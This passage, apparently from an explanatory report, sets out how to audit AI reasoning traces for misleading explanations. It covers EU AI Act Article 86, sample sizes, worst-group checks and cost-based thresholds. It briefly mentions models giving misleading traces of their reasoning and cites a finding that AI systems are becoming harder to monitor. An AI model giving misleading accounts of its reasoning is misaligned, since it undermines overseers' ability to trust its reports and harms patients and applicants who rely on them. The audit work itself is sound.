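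An accurate list of reasons would meet the standard even if someone compiled it after the decision, so the decision doesn't have to depend on the written reasons. A lender can't meet the standard by copying out the model's trace unless it has checked that the trace includes the principal reasons.

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives some people affected by a decision a right to an explanation from the organisation that used the AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. So if an official used a model's recommendation, the organisation must explain what part the recommendation played, and a trace alone can't show that. The right applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness or job applicants. Much diagnostic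 software comes under a different part of the Act, so the heart patient might not have this right.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Because the right in Article 86 concerns only those systems, any postponement may also limit its practical effect.

### How many traces to check

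If 5% of a hospital's traces are misleading, 10,000 decisions will produce about 500 misleading traces. The 5% rate is slightly below the lowest rate of misleading explanations that Mayne and colleagues reported. A count of 500 makes the stakes clearer than a score of 95%, though whether it is tolerable depends on what people do with the traces.

To show that the rate is below some limit, an auditor can examine a random sample. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no misleading traces among 299 would be:

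0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no cases in the sample would be just under 5%, so finding none supports a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. The table gives the sample size needed for other limits.

| Rate to rule out | Traces to check, with no failures | Misleading traces per 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500 |
| 1% | 299 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10 |

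Even a model with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the test, which requires 299 traces without a failure. Checking 473 traces and allowing one failure would keep the same confidence and raise the model's chance of passing to 32%. The auditor must choose between the two plans in advance, because extending the sample after a failure would weaken the guarantee.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises a misleading trace. If the auditor catches only half of them, finding none in 299 traces supports a true rate below 2%, not 1%. Automated judges can catch even fewer; one in Zaman and Srivastava's hint test missed most real disclosures. The calculation also requires independent traces. Ten traces for each of 30 patients give much less information than one trace for each of 300 patients.

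Finally, the result covers only cases like those in the sample, so it doesn't apply to a hospital with different patients or to the same model after further training. Newer models may be worse. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on the institute's pre-release tests. An auditor should therefore take a new sample whenever the model or its use changes substantially.

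### The average and the worst group

A low average rate of misleading traces can hide a group of patients whose traces are mostly misleading. For example, the hospital's misleading traces might be concentrated among patients whose prompts include a note from a senior doctor.

| Patients | Decisions | Misleading traces | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a note | 9,500 | 285 | 3% |
| With a note | 500 | 215 | 43% |
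| All | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

This model would pass a rule that allowed an average of 5% but fail a rule that no group may exceed 10%. Failing it seems right, since a patient with a note has a nearly even chance of receiving a misleading explanation. Who is in the group also matters, because doctors may add notes mainly to difficult cases, in which people are most likely to consult the trace.

A random sample of all patients is a poor way to find such a group. Among 299 patients, only about 15 would have a note. Even if none of their traces were misleading, the group's true rate could be as high as 18% at the same level of confidence. The auditor should sample the group separately.

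When an auditor looks for the worst group, some groups can look bad by chance. Suppose there are 20 groups, the true rate is 5% in all of them, and the auditor checks 50 traces from each. There is a 54% chance that at least one group will have six or more misleading traces, a rate of at least 12%. The auditor can reduce this risk by naming the groups beforehand and taking a fresh sample from any that looks bad. But ruling out a rate of 1% separately in each of 20 groups would take at least 5,980 traces.

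Both rules are useful. The average determines how many people receive misleading explanations, and the worst group's result shows whether some people bear most of that risk. But no audit can test every possible group, so good results for the named groups don't guarantee a good result for every patient.

### Whether one number could work for every audit

A universal cut-off would make models easier to compare. It would also stop developers from choosing a cut-off after seeing their results, which is a serious risk when no standard exists.

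But whether a trace meets a given threshold can depend on the test. A rule that the trace must affect the answer by at least 0.30 would reject trace B if the auditor blanked it, but accept it if the auditor replaced it with trace A.

A limit on the share of misleading traces is easier to interpret, but the right limit depends on what errors cost. If a check always finds the problem, checking a trace is worthwhile when:

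probability that the trace is misleading > cost of checking it / harm if someone relies on it

Suppose a check costs $20. If relying on a misleading trace does $2,000 of harm, the hospital should check any trace with more than a 1% chance of being misleading. The cut-off rises to 10% if the harm is $200 and falls to 0.1% if it is $20,000. Many harms to patients have no agreed price, but to use the formula, whoever sets the cut-off must at least state how serious they think an error would be.

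What counts as misleading also varies with the question. A patient and a monitor need to know different things, and a universal limit would have to ignore that difference or define "misleading" so broadly that nearly every trace would fail.

A regulator could get most of the benefits of a universal threshold by setting one for each use before anyone runs the tests. For credit refusals, the rule might require 95% confidence that, in each named group of applicants, fewer than 1% of explanations omit a principal reason. Lenders would all face the same standard. A lender with five named groups could meet it by checking 299 random refusals from each, 1,495 in total, and finding no such omissions.
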